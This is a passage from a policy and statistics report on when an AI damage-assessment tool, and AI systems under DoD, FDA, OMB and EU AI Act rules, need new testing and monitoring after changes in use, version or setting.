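where $s$ is the tool's sensitivity and $1-t$ is its false alarm rate. Even a poor tool can meet this condition. But the agency probably has a better alternative than choosing at random. If residents' phone calls led inspectors to buildings of which half were damaged, the first 100 visits would find 50, and relying on the tool instead would leave people waiting longer for help.

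How inspectors use the flags matters as much as the error rates. If the flags only set the order of visits, inspectors would still visit the 80 damaged buildings that the tool missed, only later, but if they never went to unflagged buildings, nobody would find those 80. Limiting how a weak tool is used can therefore make it acceptable, provided that staff keep to the limit when they are busy.

Officials may give too little weight to the harm that refusal can cause. An inquiry can trace the approval to them if the tool fails on night flights they allowed, but if they refuse and a family waits an extra day for help, nobody may connect the delay with their decision. OMB partly addresses this by requiring the impact assessment to cover the potential effects of "using or not using AI".

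Recalibration means adjusting a system's cutoff or its risk estimates without changing how it ranks cases. It is often the easiest repair. On a foreign coast with pale roofs, the tool might find only 75% of damaged buildings and flag 2% of intact ones. Lowering the cutoff might raise these figures to 88% and 6%, which would meet the agency's minimum. The foreign agency would have to confirm them on buildings it hadn't used to choose the cutoff. The second version of Epic's sepsis model likewise needed very different cutoffs at different health systems.

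A new cutoff would not make the tool good enough at night. The tool would need a lower cutoff to find 85% of damaged buildings instead of 60%, but lowering the cutoff can't reduce its false alarm rate from 20% to 8%. The agency would have to retrain the tool on night photographs, limit its use or wait for daylight.

Retraining creates a new version, which the old tests don't cover. A tool retrained on night photographs might become less accurate on daytime ones, so the agency would have to repeat the daytime test or keep the old version for daytime use. Retraining also requires labelled examples from the new setting. The agency could get these for night flights by photographing the same buildings the next morning, but it might have to wait years for enough local wildfires.

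The agency should compare the tool with possible replacements before paying to retrain it for wildfires. One candidate is SIREN, the satellite system that researchers have applied to two California fires. The agency could run both systems on images of the same burned suburb, where inspectors have recorded the damage. Until then, it has little reason to expect its storm tool to work well enough on wildfire damage.

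### What civilian agencies do in practice

Federal agencies are adding AI uses quickly. GAO found that 11 agencies reported 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, and that their generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the total rose from 40 to 229, according to Harris. These figures come from public inventories, which count uses but don't necessarily show how far each one has spread, so a tool that moved from one veterans' hospital to fifty could still be a single entry.

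The inventories also have gaps. GAO had recommended that VA supply missing information and correct errors in its inventory, and Harris reported in September 2025 that the department still hadn't done so. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. The agency published its first inventory, which listed seven uses, in March 2026.

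Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply OMB's minimum practices to high-impact AI uses or stop those uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done. VA had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. These examples suggest the deadline led some agencies to review their systems and withdraw a few.

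Other agencies had made less progress. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring plans as unfinished. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security, among others, had posted no updated inventory and didn't respond to FedScoop. The agencies had had plenty of notice, since many of the practices date from an earlier OMB memorandum of March 2024.

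Some agencies reclassified systems so that the practices no longer applied. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management system, and the Department of Energy for two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory. These decisions may have been correct, since an assistant that drafts emails isn't a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But the classification depends on what people do with the system. If a manager at the laboratory began using Copilot to reject job applicants, that use could be high-impact even though the software and its inventory entry hadn't changed.

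Hiring shows how fine this distinction can be. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for pre-employment screening. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI uses that support the evaluation of applicants likely fall outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Both positions can be right if a person actually evaluates each applicant. But a busy office might start by reading the AI's summaries alongside the applications and end up reading only the summaries, which would expand the AI's role without anyone proposing a new use.

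There is also a case against adding more rules. GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements as of July 2025, and officials at 10 of 12 agencies told it that existing policies, such as those on data privacy, could make it harder to adopt generative AI. A short expansion procedure that reuses the impact assessment would be easier for these agencies to follow than a separate set of forms.

GAO's recent reviews of civilian agencies focused on inventories, purchasing, privacy and the management of generative AI. They weren't designed to measure how often agencies identify conditions before expanding a system, so compliance with practice 4.5 remains largely unknown. The closest evidence concerns what agencies learn from one another. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (GAO, 2026) examined 13 purchases at four departments and agencies, including VA and Homeland Security, and found that none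 of the four systematically collected lessons from buying AI, which could include which testing requirements to put in a contract. Without those lessons, an agency that wants to adopt a system already in use elsewhere may have to repeat old tests or, worse, may assume someone else has done them. All four agreed to GAO's recommendation to start collecting these lessons.

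## Which changes should require new testing

When an official at the damage agency approves a use of the tool, the approval is based on the camera, model version and staffing at the time. Any of these can change a month later without anyone telling the official. A re-validation trigger is a change, defined in advance, that requires new testing before use continues or widens. Triggers keep the agency from having to rely on someone happening to raise a concern in time.

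### How a trigger works

A trigger for new testing needs to specify the change, how it will be noticed, who must act, and the system's status in the meantime. The damage agency might base the following triggers on its scope record.

| Change | How the agency notices | Who must act | Status in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster other than a storm | The request form asks for the type of disaster. | Head of inspections | No use of the tool |
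| Sun lower than 25 degrees | Software works out the sun's height from the time and place in each photograph file. | Analyst on duty | Analysts assess those photographs without the tool. |
| New model version | The contract obliges the developer to give 30 days' notice. | Technical lead | The old version stays in use. |
| More than 300 flags per analyst in a day | The software counts them. | Shift leader | Extra flags wait until an analyst is free. |
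| A town with more than 30% flat roofs | The building map includes roof types. | Head of inspections | Use continues, but inspectors also visit some unflagged flat-roofed buildings. |

Without the last column, a tool that "requires new testing" could stay in use for the six months that the testing takes. The right status during testing depends on what the agency can use instead. After a model update, it can keep using the old version, which it has already tested. For wildfires there is no tested version, so the table rules out any use.

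Some changes are also much easier to notice than others. A photograph file contains the time of the flight, but no file shows that analysts have started approving flags after a two-second glance. To notice that, the agency would have to track how often analysts reject flags and set a statistical alarm on that rate.

The person who must act should be able to stop the tool, and needs a deputy to cover holidays. It helps if that person doesn't manage the project that a test would delay.

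### What DoD requires once a system is in service

DoD Manual 5000.101 requires the programme manager, the official responsible for delivering a system, to plan how to maintain it after it enters operational use. The plan must include the criteria that will trigger further operational testing, live fire testing (which covers how well a system survives attack and how much damage it does) and performance reports.

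The programme's test strategy must list the performance measures that testers will have to re-evaluate as the system and the threats around it change. DoD's examples of changes to the system are new sensors, new data and new data feeds. The strategy must also include a monitoring plan to identify changes in the design or environment that may call for more testing.

Suppose army engineers bought the damage tool and then fitted their aircraft with a thermal camera. Because the sensor is new, testers would again measure how many damaged buildings the tool finds and how many intact ones it flags. They should also measure how many false flags the analysts catch, since thermal images would be unfamiliar to them too. The Air Force's missile detector did badly on data from a second sensor, which is the kind of change this rule should cover.

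The manual also covers changes that a manager might not recognize as changes. Training a model twice on the same data can produce two different models, because training involves chance, and DoD tells testers to take this into account. A retrained damage tool is therefore a new version even if the developer added no photographs. Developers may also compress a model to run on a smaller computer, such as one aboard a drone, and DoD requires evaluators to consider the effects. Each test plan must explain when, how and how often developers train the models, and which tests follow.

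DoD does not set a general rule on whether a system may stay in use while testers respond to a trigger. It requires test organisations to support the monitoring of fielded systems, for example with automatic alerts, and to support ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version or safer mode. A general order to stop using systems during this period would be a mistake, because a ship under missile attack may be safer with a doubtful defence system than with none. But a programme could meet these requirements without anyone deciding what to do with the system while testers respond.

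Leaving the criteria to the programme manager makes some sense, because a mine detector and a translation tool need different triggers for new testing. However, the manager is also responsible for cost and schedule, and every trigger could delay the programme. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reviews the test plans of programmes on the oversight list, which offers some protection against weak criteria, but that office now has fewer staff to do this.

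### When approval no longer covers an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense has a stricter rule for autonomous weapons, which *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

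Paragraph 4.1.a of the directive deals with variants of a weapon that has already passed this review. The earlier approval doesn't cover a variant if any of the following "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operating environments
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures that the military expects from an enemy.

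The difference must also "fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". The variant then needs both rounds of senior approval, while the original weapon keeps its approval.

The second condition makes the result depend on how officials worded the first approval. If they approved a drone to attack "armoured vehicles in open country", that wording would still cover a move from a desert to farmland full of tractors, even though this might be a substantial change of environment. An approval for "tanks in the desert" would not cover the move. A broad first line in the damage agency's scope record would cause the same problem.

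The list covers changes of place, population, task and version, but omits users, scale and connected equipment. A weapon variant that flies in groups of 500 instead of alone could keep the same algorithm, mission and targets, yet give its operators far less time to notice a mistake. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes a separate requirement that operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, which the military must review periodically. That helps when users change, but it doesn't trigger a new senior review of the weapon.

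The word "variant" also leaves it unclear what happens when a commander uses an unaltered weapon somewhere new. Another paragraph partly fills this gap by requiring commanders to use these weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and approval, and to get specific approval before using an exempt weapon outside its exemption. For example, a gun that shoots down rockets aimed at a staffed base, under an operator's supervision, is exempt from senior review. The exemption covers only materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people, so a commander would need approval to use the gun against people approaching the fence.

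The Department of Defense sets a much lower threshold for testing than for senior review. After a weapon's initial operational testing, any further change must undergo appropriate testing to make sure it hasn't weakened critical safety features. Testers look for new operating states, which are the conditions a system can be in, such as searching, tracking or waiting for an operator. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can require a tailored test of each new or revised state. If an update changes how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test. For example, an update that let a weapon go from tracking to firing without waiting for the operator would clearly warrant another operational test, even though it added no new state.

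The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't mention the section on testing, so a weapon that skips the review should still go through its tests. The clause sets no expiry date for waivers, whereas civilian agencies must certify each year that their waivers under OMB's rules are still valid.

Outsiders can't tell how well the variant clause works. In FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, which predates the 2023 revision, an official confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review. After the revision, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials would not discuss which weapons had been or would be reviewed. Perhaps few weapons need a review, or perhaps their owners tend to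 conclude that an exemption applies. The military service or agency that owns a weapon is responsible for submitting it, and if the owner asks, the directive's working group advises on whether the weapon needs review.

### Further occasions in the Responsible AI Toolkit

The *RAI Toolkit* is a set of questions to help military project teams assess the risks of their AI systems. Its "use" stage has the broadest list of reasons to update an assessment, including new features, training data outside the scope of the original datasets, drift, new risks, and changes in technology, society or geopolitics.

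The last few items would make poor triggers. The geopolitical context changes every week, and two people would seldom agree on when it had changed enough to require a test. These items are more useful as topics for a scheduled review, and the toolkit also recommends regular risk assessments.

Teams should also watch for novel uses, for users who are losing their skills, and for people who repurpose the system by combining it with new technology. This matters because the variant clause and the manual's examples mostly concern changes to a system or its surroundings, and might not cover a clerk who uses an unchanged tool for a new task. The toolkit also advises teams to set procedures for switching off or rolling back a system that behaves in unintended ways, and to define conditions for retiring it automatically.

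### Which DoD rules are still in force

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, ordered DoW to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, or by 3 September, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. In mid-August 2026, DoW still listed the directive with its January 2023 date and no amendments. No new version appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 wording remains the best available guide to the rule.

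Manual 5000.101 is also unchanged, but the June memorandum requires the department to bring all its relevant policies into line and review them annually, so the manual may change. The toolkit, which was online in September 2025, is guidance, not regulation. It has some indirect force because the manual directs testers to fit their work into the toolkit's life cycle.

The memorandum could lead to looser or stricter testing requirements, because the White House wants agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment but also wants rigorous testing. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Arizona senator Gallego (2026) asked what would mitigate the risks if a revision accelerated fielding or compressed testing. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego doubted that the department had analysed the risks sufficiently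 and warned of friendly fire and harm to civilians. The memorandum doesn't order the department to weaken the variant clause, but a very small edit could weaken it. For instance, deleting "operational environments" from the list would remove the item that most directly concerns a move to a new place.

### Agreeing on changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers settle some of these questions in advance. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new submission.

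The FDA's December 2024 final guidance on these plans for AI software describes three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and includes the results the new version must achieve. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

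For example, the maker of an eye-screening tool might plan to support two more cameras. Its protocol could require 500 labelled photographs from each camera and a minimum sensitivity of 90%. If the tool reached 93% on one camera and 84% on the other, the maker could release the update for the first camera only. The maker and the FDA would have agreed on the 90% minimum before anyone knew the results, so the maker couldn't argue afterwards that 84% was close enough.

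A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker has to judge whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change in intended use. If either is true, the maker needs a new clearance before selling the changed device.

The plans cover only changes that the maker can foresee, and they generally have to keep the device within its intended use. They also have little effect on how hospitals use a device, because US law lets doctors use a legally marketed device for a condition that its maker never tested. For example, a clinic would not have to ask the FDA before it began screening children with an eye tool cleared for adults.

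### Changes of purpose under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Before a high-risk system goes into use, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same deployer keeps using it. This is a later change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined and documented at the initial assessment don't count. The FDA's predetermined change control plans for medical devices are similar.

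A deployer can become a provider by changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, as in the example of screening CVs with Copilot. It can also become one by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying one. In each case, it would have to document and assess a system it didn't build. The original provider must normally help by providing information, but not if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one.

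The Act's wording seems to leave a gap. The rule on changed purposes applies to systems that were not high-risk before. If a system was already high-risk, the deployer must have made a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change to the system. If a deployer moves a high-risk system from one high-risk purpose to another without changing the software, the deployer could argue that it has not changed the system. A regulator could reply that the purpose is part of what the provider assessed.

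The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Organisations should therefore check the current consolidated text before relying on the 2024 dates.

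### The damage tool under each set of rules

| Rules | What counts as a change | Who decides | Whether use must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Whatever meets the programme's own criteria, such as a new sensor or data feed | Programme manager, with outside review for programmes on the oversight list | No general rule |
| DoD Directive 3000.09 | A substantial difference in one of five features that takes a variant outside the earlier approval | The weapon's owner submits it and senior officials approve it. | The variant must wait unless it has a waiver. The approved weapon can stay in use. |
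| FDA | A change outside an agreed plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | The maker at first, then the FDA | The new version must wait. The old one can stay in use. |
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance or purpose, or a new purpose that makes a system high-risk | The provider, or the deployer that makes the change | The changed system or new purpose must wait for an assessment. |

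Most of these rules wouldn't apply to the hypothetical agency, because it is civilian and its tool is neither a weapon nor a medical device. If they did apply, they would treat its two proposals quite differently.

Wildfires are the clearer case. Under the directive's list, burned houses would count as a new kind of target and a burned suburb as a new environment, so an approval for storm damage wouldn't cover a wildfire variant. Under the FDA's approach, wildfire damage would be like a new disease, so the developer would probably need a new clearance to sell the tool for it, but an agency that began using the tool after fires would not. Under the manual, the need for new testing depends on whether the programme manager thought to include the type of disaster in the criteria.

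Under the EU's AI Act, the answer depends on what the agency does with the flags. Scheduling building inspections is probably not a high-risk use, but the Act treats AI that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services as high-risk. If the agency began to send firefighters to flagged houses first, the tool's purpose would change and the agency could become its provider. This new use would matter more than the wildfire damage itself.

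Night flights are harder to classify. If the agency bought a thermal camera for them, the manual's example of a new sensor would apply. With the old camera, only the surroundings would change, and officials could disagree about whether darkness is a substantial difference. In the EU, night use might change the intended purpose if the provider had specified daylight, but this would create no new duties for a tool that wasn't high-risk before or after the change.

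The FDA's method suits the night flights best. The agency and the developer could agree now on a test of, say, 1,000 buildings photographed at night and again the next morning. Night use would begin only after the tool met both minimums already in the scope record.

### What counts as "substantial"

The Department of Defense and the EU both use the word "substantial", and the FDA uses "significantly". This wording is circular because the agency can't know whether darkness makes a substantial difference to the damage tool until it has run the night test that the wording is supposed to trigger. Until then, a manager who expects good results can sincerely call the change minor.

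One remedy is to treat any conflict with the scope record as substantial until someone shows otherwise. Another is to run a quick check to decide whether a full test is worthwhile. A small check can reveal a large drop in performance but can't rule out a moderate one. Suppose the agency photographs 50 damaged buildings at night. If the tool finds 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%, well below the minimum of 85%, so the agency can refuse night use without a larger test. If it finds 40, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%, which includes the minimum, so the agency needs more photographs.

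Replacing all the vague words with numbers would create other problems. A rule that requires testing for any town more than 200 kilometres away would apply to a nearly identical town up the coast but not to a very different one just inland. Vague wording lets an official act on a change that nobody had listed. The damage agency would probably do best to use definite triggers for the changes it can foresee and a general clause for the rest.

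### Many small changes

A threshold for each change can miss a gradual decline. Let $s_k$ be the share of damaged buildings that the tool finds after its $k$th update, with $s_0$ as the validated figure. The agency might require a full test whenever an update loses at least 3 percentage points compared with the version before it:

$$s_{k-1} - s_k \ge 0.03.$$

Five updates could then lose 2 points each and take the tool from 90% to 80%, well below the agency's minimum, without a single full test. The agency can prevent this by comparing each update with the last validated version:

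$$s_0 - s_k \ge 0.03.$$

The second update now triggers the test because it brings the total loss to 4 points. The FDA's guidance addresses part of this problem by having makers assess the combined effect of all the changes in a plan.

Conditions of use can also change in small steps. Pilots might fly with the sun at 24 degrees, then at 21, then at 17, and each flight would seem much like the one before. Here too, the agency should compare each flight with the scope record, not with last month's flights.

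Some slow changes never appear as a decision, such as coastal towns replacing their shingle roofs with metal ones. For these, the agency could also require a new test on a fixed schedule, such as every spring before the storm season. A change could then go unnoticed for at most about a year.

### Changes that the other side can't see

The developer of the damage tool and the agency using it would each know about only some of the changes that should lead to a test. The developer might never hear that the agency had begun using the tool after wildfires, and the agency might not notice that the developer had replaced the model.

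The agency's contract could require the developer to give notice of every new version, and the agency to tell the developer about new uses. A White House memorandum on national security has a requirement similar to the first. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. "Materially" raises the same question as "substantially", so it would be better for a contract to require notice of all changes and let the agency judge which ones matter.

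The memorandum also says that no company may have the power to prevent the use of such a system. This is reasonable, since a supplier shouldn't be able to switch off a system in the middle of a battle. But a developer who learned of an unsafe new use could then only warn the government. The decision to stop would be left to the people who had started the new use, or to their superiors.

Even under a good contract, the agency's managers can't report uses they don't know about. If an analyst lends the tool to a friend in the planning department, neither side will send a notice. The agency could check the tool's records for unusual activity, such as photographs from towns with no recent storm, and occasionally ask staff what they use it for.

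### Triggers that go off too often

It may seem safest to require a full test after every change, but testing delays good updates as well as bad ones. Let $p$ be the share of updates that make the tool worse, $L$ the number of damaged buildings that a bad update would cause the agency to miss before someone noticed, and $g$ the number of extra buildings that a good update would have found during the delay. Leaving aside the cost of the test itself, testing every update is worthwhile if

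$$p\,L > (1-p)\,g.$$

Suppose a storm hits one town every two weeks during the season and damages 200 buildings each time, and fully testing an update takes two weeks. Eleven in 12 updates are good and raise the share of damaged buildings found from 90% to 93%, so delaying one for testing means missing 6 more buildings. The other one in 12 lowers the share to 75%, which means missing 30 more buildings per town until staff notice. If they would notice after one town, testing prevents an average of 2.5 missed buildings per update but causes 5.5. If they would notice only after six towns, testing prevents 15 and still causes 5.5. The case for testing every update is therefore much stronger where errors are hard to see, as they are when inspectors never visit unflagged buildings.

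Requiring new testing often also changes how people behave. Developers may postpone security fixes or save up improvements for one large release a year, which makes it harder to find which change caused a fault. Staff who have signed off 20 harmless updates are likely to read the 21st less carefully, and managers have more reason to describe a change as minor.

Requiring a full operational test after every change has another drawback for weapons, because an enemy can change its decoys within days. The Department of Defense requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms, but that ability would be of little use if every correction had to wait months for a test.

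For software changes, the directive calls for automated checks where feasible and larger tests for new behaviour. The same approach would suit the damage agency. It could run every new version on its 2,000 labelled buildings in about an hour, and repeat the test with analysts only if the results changed or the developer had altered what the analysts see. The automated check would not detect a change in the outside world, because the 2,000 photographs stay the same.

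After a few years, the agency could review which triggers had ever changed a decision and relax some of the others. It should be careful with triggers that guard against rare but serious failures. If a type of change has passed ten tests in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That might be acceptable for a new map colour, but not for a change that could send inspectors to the wrong half of a town.

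## Testing again and monitoring in the new setting

Suppose an agency abroad wants to use the damage tool after storms on its own coast. It would compare its conditions with those the tool was validated for, decide which earlier results still count, and test the tool on local buildings. It would then run the tool without acting on its flags, put it into use in stages, and monitor it for as long as it stays in use.

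### Comparing conditions and keeping what still counts

The foreign agency can start from the scope record and add a column for its own coast.

| Field | Original test | New coast | What still counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Model 2.3 | Model 2.3 | Checks for software faults |
| Camera | Camera A | Camera A | Checks that the tool can read the files |
| Roofs | Mostly dark shingle | Mostly pale tile | The list of known failures, but not the error rates |
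| Reviewers | Analysts with a two-day course | Volunteers with an hour's training | Nothing about how many false flags people catch |
| Damage | 12% to 31% of buildings | About 2% after a typical storm | Nothing about the share of flags that are correct |

Old results that no longer count as evidence can still help the agency plan a new test. It can use the 90% sensitivity to estimate roughly how large the test needs to be, and the known trouble with blue tarpaulins is a reason to include some in the test. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a review of AI for breathing problems around surgery, recommends matching the amount of validation to how widely hospitals will use a model and the harm its mistakes could cause. By that standard, a tool that only sets the order of visits needs less new evidence than one that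 decides who gets a visit.

### How many buildings to check

To estimate a proportion $p$ to within $d$ either way at 95% confidence, the standard formula for the number of cases is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

If the agency expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants to know it to within 5 percentage points, it needs a sample of 139 damaged buildings. It can't pick these out in advance, because it relies on the tool to find them. If 2% of buildings are damaged, inspectors have to check about $139/0.02 = 6{,}950$ randomly chosen buildings. At half an hour each, that would take one inspector roughly two years.

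Checking every flagged building but only some of the others saves work but leaves the agency unable to tell a good tool from a poor one. Among 6,950 buildings, the tool would flag about 466, of which 125 would be damaged, and it would miss another 14 damaged buildings. If inspectors checked all the flagged buildings and 1,000 of the unflagged ones, they would do nearly 80% less work and expect to find about two of the missed buildings. But two in 1,000 is compatible with anything from about 2 to 47 missed buildings in total, so the tool's sensitivity could be anywhere from 73% to 99%.

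The agency could instead wait for a severe storm. If 20% of buildings were damaged, it would need to check only 695. However, the tool most often misses damaged buildings surrounded by intact ones, and a severe storm leaves fewer of these. The estimate would be precise but would probably overstate how well the tool performs in ordinary storms.

The formula also assumes that the buildings are independent, which buildings photographed on the same flight are not. If each town contributes $m$ damaged buildings and $\rho$ measures how alike results within a town are, the agency should multiply the sample by

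$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 35 damaged buildings per town and a modest $\rho$ of 0.05, this comes to 2.7, so the agency needs about 375 damaged buildings from 11 towns. It would learn much more from a few buildings in each of many towns than from a thorough survey of one town.

### What a clean test can't rule out

Some failures are serious enough that even a few would be too many, such as a mapping error that puts flags on the wrong street. Suppose the agency tests for this and finds no such errors. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-f)^n$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is

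$$f \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean around 4,000 misplaced flags or blanks in a region of 400,000 buildings. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the agency would need 30,000 trials without a failure. If mapping errors affect whole flights, 300 buildings from three flights amount to closer to three independent trials than 300.

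The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems notes that many failures with serious consequences are very rare, and recommends continued testing after the military accepts a system. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), a briefing on the department's AI guidebook, says that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI systems. Good results before release are therefore a reason to start using a system carefully while continuing to look for faults.

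### Choosing pass marks before seeing results

The foreign agency should write down the minimum results it will accept before the test starts. NIST recommends defining acceptable performance limits and the corrections to make if a system falls outside them. The agency should base these limits on the consequences of mistakes and on how well its existing method works. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests comparing autonomous systems with trained people, but warns that a relevant human standard may not exist. If the agency's current street survey finds 80% of damaged buildings in the first week, a tool that finds 75% would need another advantage, such as producing a map two days sooner.

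The agency also has to decide how to treat uncertainty. A sample large enough to estimate the tool's sensitivity can be too small to show that the sensitivity is adequate. Suppose the agency requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 85%. With 139 damaged buildings, a tool with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass only about half the time, because its interval would typically start almost exactly at 85%. The agency would need about 360 damaged buildings to give such a tool an 80% chance of passing.

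Without a fixed rule, managers can repeat a test until they like the result. A tool that finds only 83% of damaged buildings has about a 37% chance of scoring 85% or more by luck in a test with 50 damaged buildings. If the agency runs four such tests and keeps the best result, the chance rises to about 84%. The agency should therefore state in its plan how many tests it will run and how it will combine the results.

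The pass marks should also cover subgroups, because the tool was weak on isolated buildings despite its overall 90%. For systems that assess people, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* tells auditors to examine whether performance differs across populations. Weak groups need larger samples, since measuring a 65% sensitivity to within 5 points takes 350 damaged buildings rather than 139. The agency probably can't test that many for every kind of roof, so it should choose in advance the few groups where problems are most likely. If it compared 20 groups afterwards, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one looked unusual through luck alone.

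### Running the tool without acting on it

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, describe how a hospital could use one. The hospital first tests the model on its past records. It then runs the model silently and compares the recorded predictions with what happened to the patients. Finally, it tunes the model on the data from the silent period. They add that even a small amount of local data from a short period can be useful for this.

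A silent trial tests accuracy and can also reveal problems with live data. Live photographs arrive late, in odd formats or with the wrong coordinates, whereas someone has usually cleaned up the stored ones. The review of breathing complications recommends silent trials partly to check the data and the workflow before predictions influence anyone's care.

If the foreign agency tunes the tool on photographs from its silent trial, it should set aside the photographs from some storms for the final test. A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the flags. It would have missed much of the trouble with Google's eye model in Thailand, which arose because clinics used the model's output.

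### Releasing it in stages

The agency can learn how people respond by starting small. The Department of Defense guidebook describes task-based certification, in which officials approve an autonomous system for a few tasks in limited operations and add more as evidence accumulates. The stages for the damage tool might look like this.

| Stage | How inspectors use the flags | Condition for moving on | Reason to stop |
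|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | They don't see them. | The tool meets its minimums on about 360 damaged buildings. | More than 1% of photographs fail to match the building map. |
| One district | The flags set the order of visits, but inspectors still visit every building. | Volunteers catch at least 80% of false flags. | The tool misses 11 or more of the first 50 damaged buildings. |
| Whole coast | The flags decide the first week's visits. Inspectors also visit some unflagged buildings at random. | None, because this is the final stage. | Random visits suggest that sensitivity has fallen below 85%. |

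The limit of 11 missed buildings in the second stage is a compromise. If the tool still finds 90% of damaged buildings, it has only about a 1% chance of missing 11 or more out of 50 and being stopped. If its sensitivity has fallen to 70%, the chance of stopping it is about 92%, but at 80%, which is also below the minimum, the chance is only about 42%. A stage this small can catch a severe decline, but the agency needs more cases to detect a moderate one reliably.

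Visiting every building in the second stage is expensive, but it is the agency's best chance to see what the tool misses in actual use, because in later stages inspectors will mostly visit the buildings it flags.

### Planning what to monitor

Under practice 4.1, one of three monitoring practices in GAO's framework, an agency should have a monitoring plan, and how often it checks the system should suit the use and the harm a wrong output could do. GAO gives the example that object recognition software may need less frequent checks than software for detecting phishing emails, because objects keep their appearance while fraudsters change tactics to avoid detection. The damage tool is somewhere between the two. Roofs change slowly, but each storm hits a new set of towns, so checking after every storm makes more sense than checking every month.

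Practice 4.2 is to establish how much drift is acceptable. GAO distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs compared with the training data, from model drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs. An agency should set an acceptable range for each component based on its purpose and risks, and may need to retrain a component that goes outside that range. GAO doesn't specify how to measure drift or how much to accept, which leaves the hardest part to the agency. The agency should compare new photographs with the test data as well as the training data, because its evidence of how well the system works covers only conditions like those in the test.

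Practice 4.3 is to record the results and any corrections, including how often the agency had to make them and whether they helped. If the damage agency lowers the tool's cutoff three times in two years, each change may look sensible on its own, but the agency would see from the record that something is steadily getting worse.

### Measuring drift

One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used to monitor credit scores. It divides cases into groups and compares their shares. If group $i$ made up a share $a_i$ of the test and makes up $b_i$ of recent cases, then

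$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (b_i - a_i)\,\ln\frac{b_i}{a_i}.$$

Suppose 75% of the buildings in the home agency's test had shingle roofs, 20% metal and 5% flat, and a later storm hits towns where the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The three roof types add 0.10, 0.04 and 0.21 to the population stability index, for a total of 0.35. Many companies treat a score above 0.2 as an alarm.

In this case the alarm would be useful. The tool found 93% of damaged shingle-roofed buildings, 85% of metal-roofed ones and 65% of flat-roofed ones. If those rates hold and all three types are equally likely to suffer damage, its overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%, which is the minimum.

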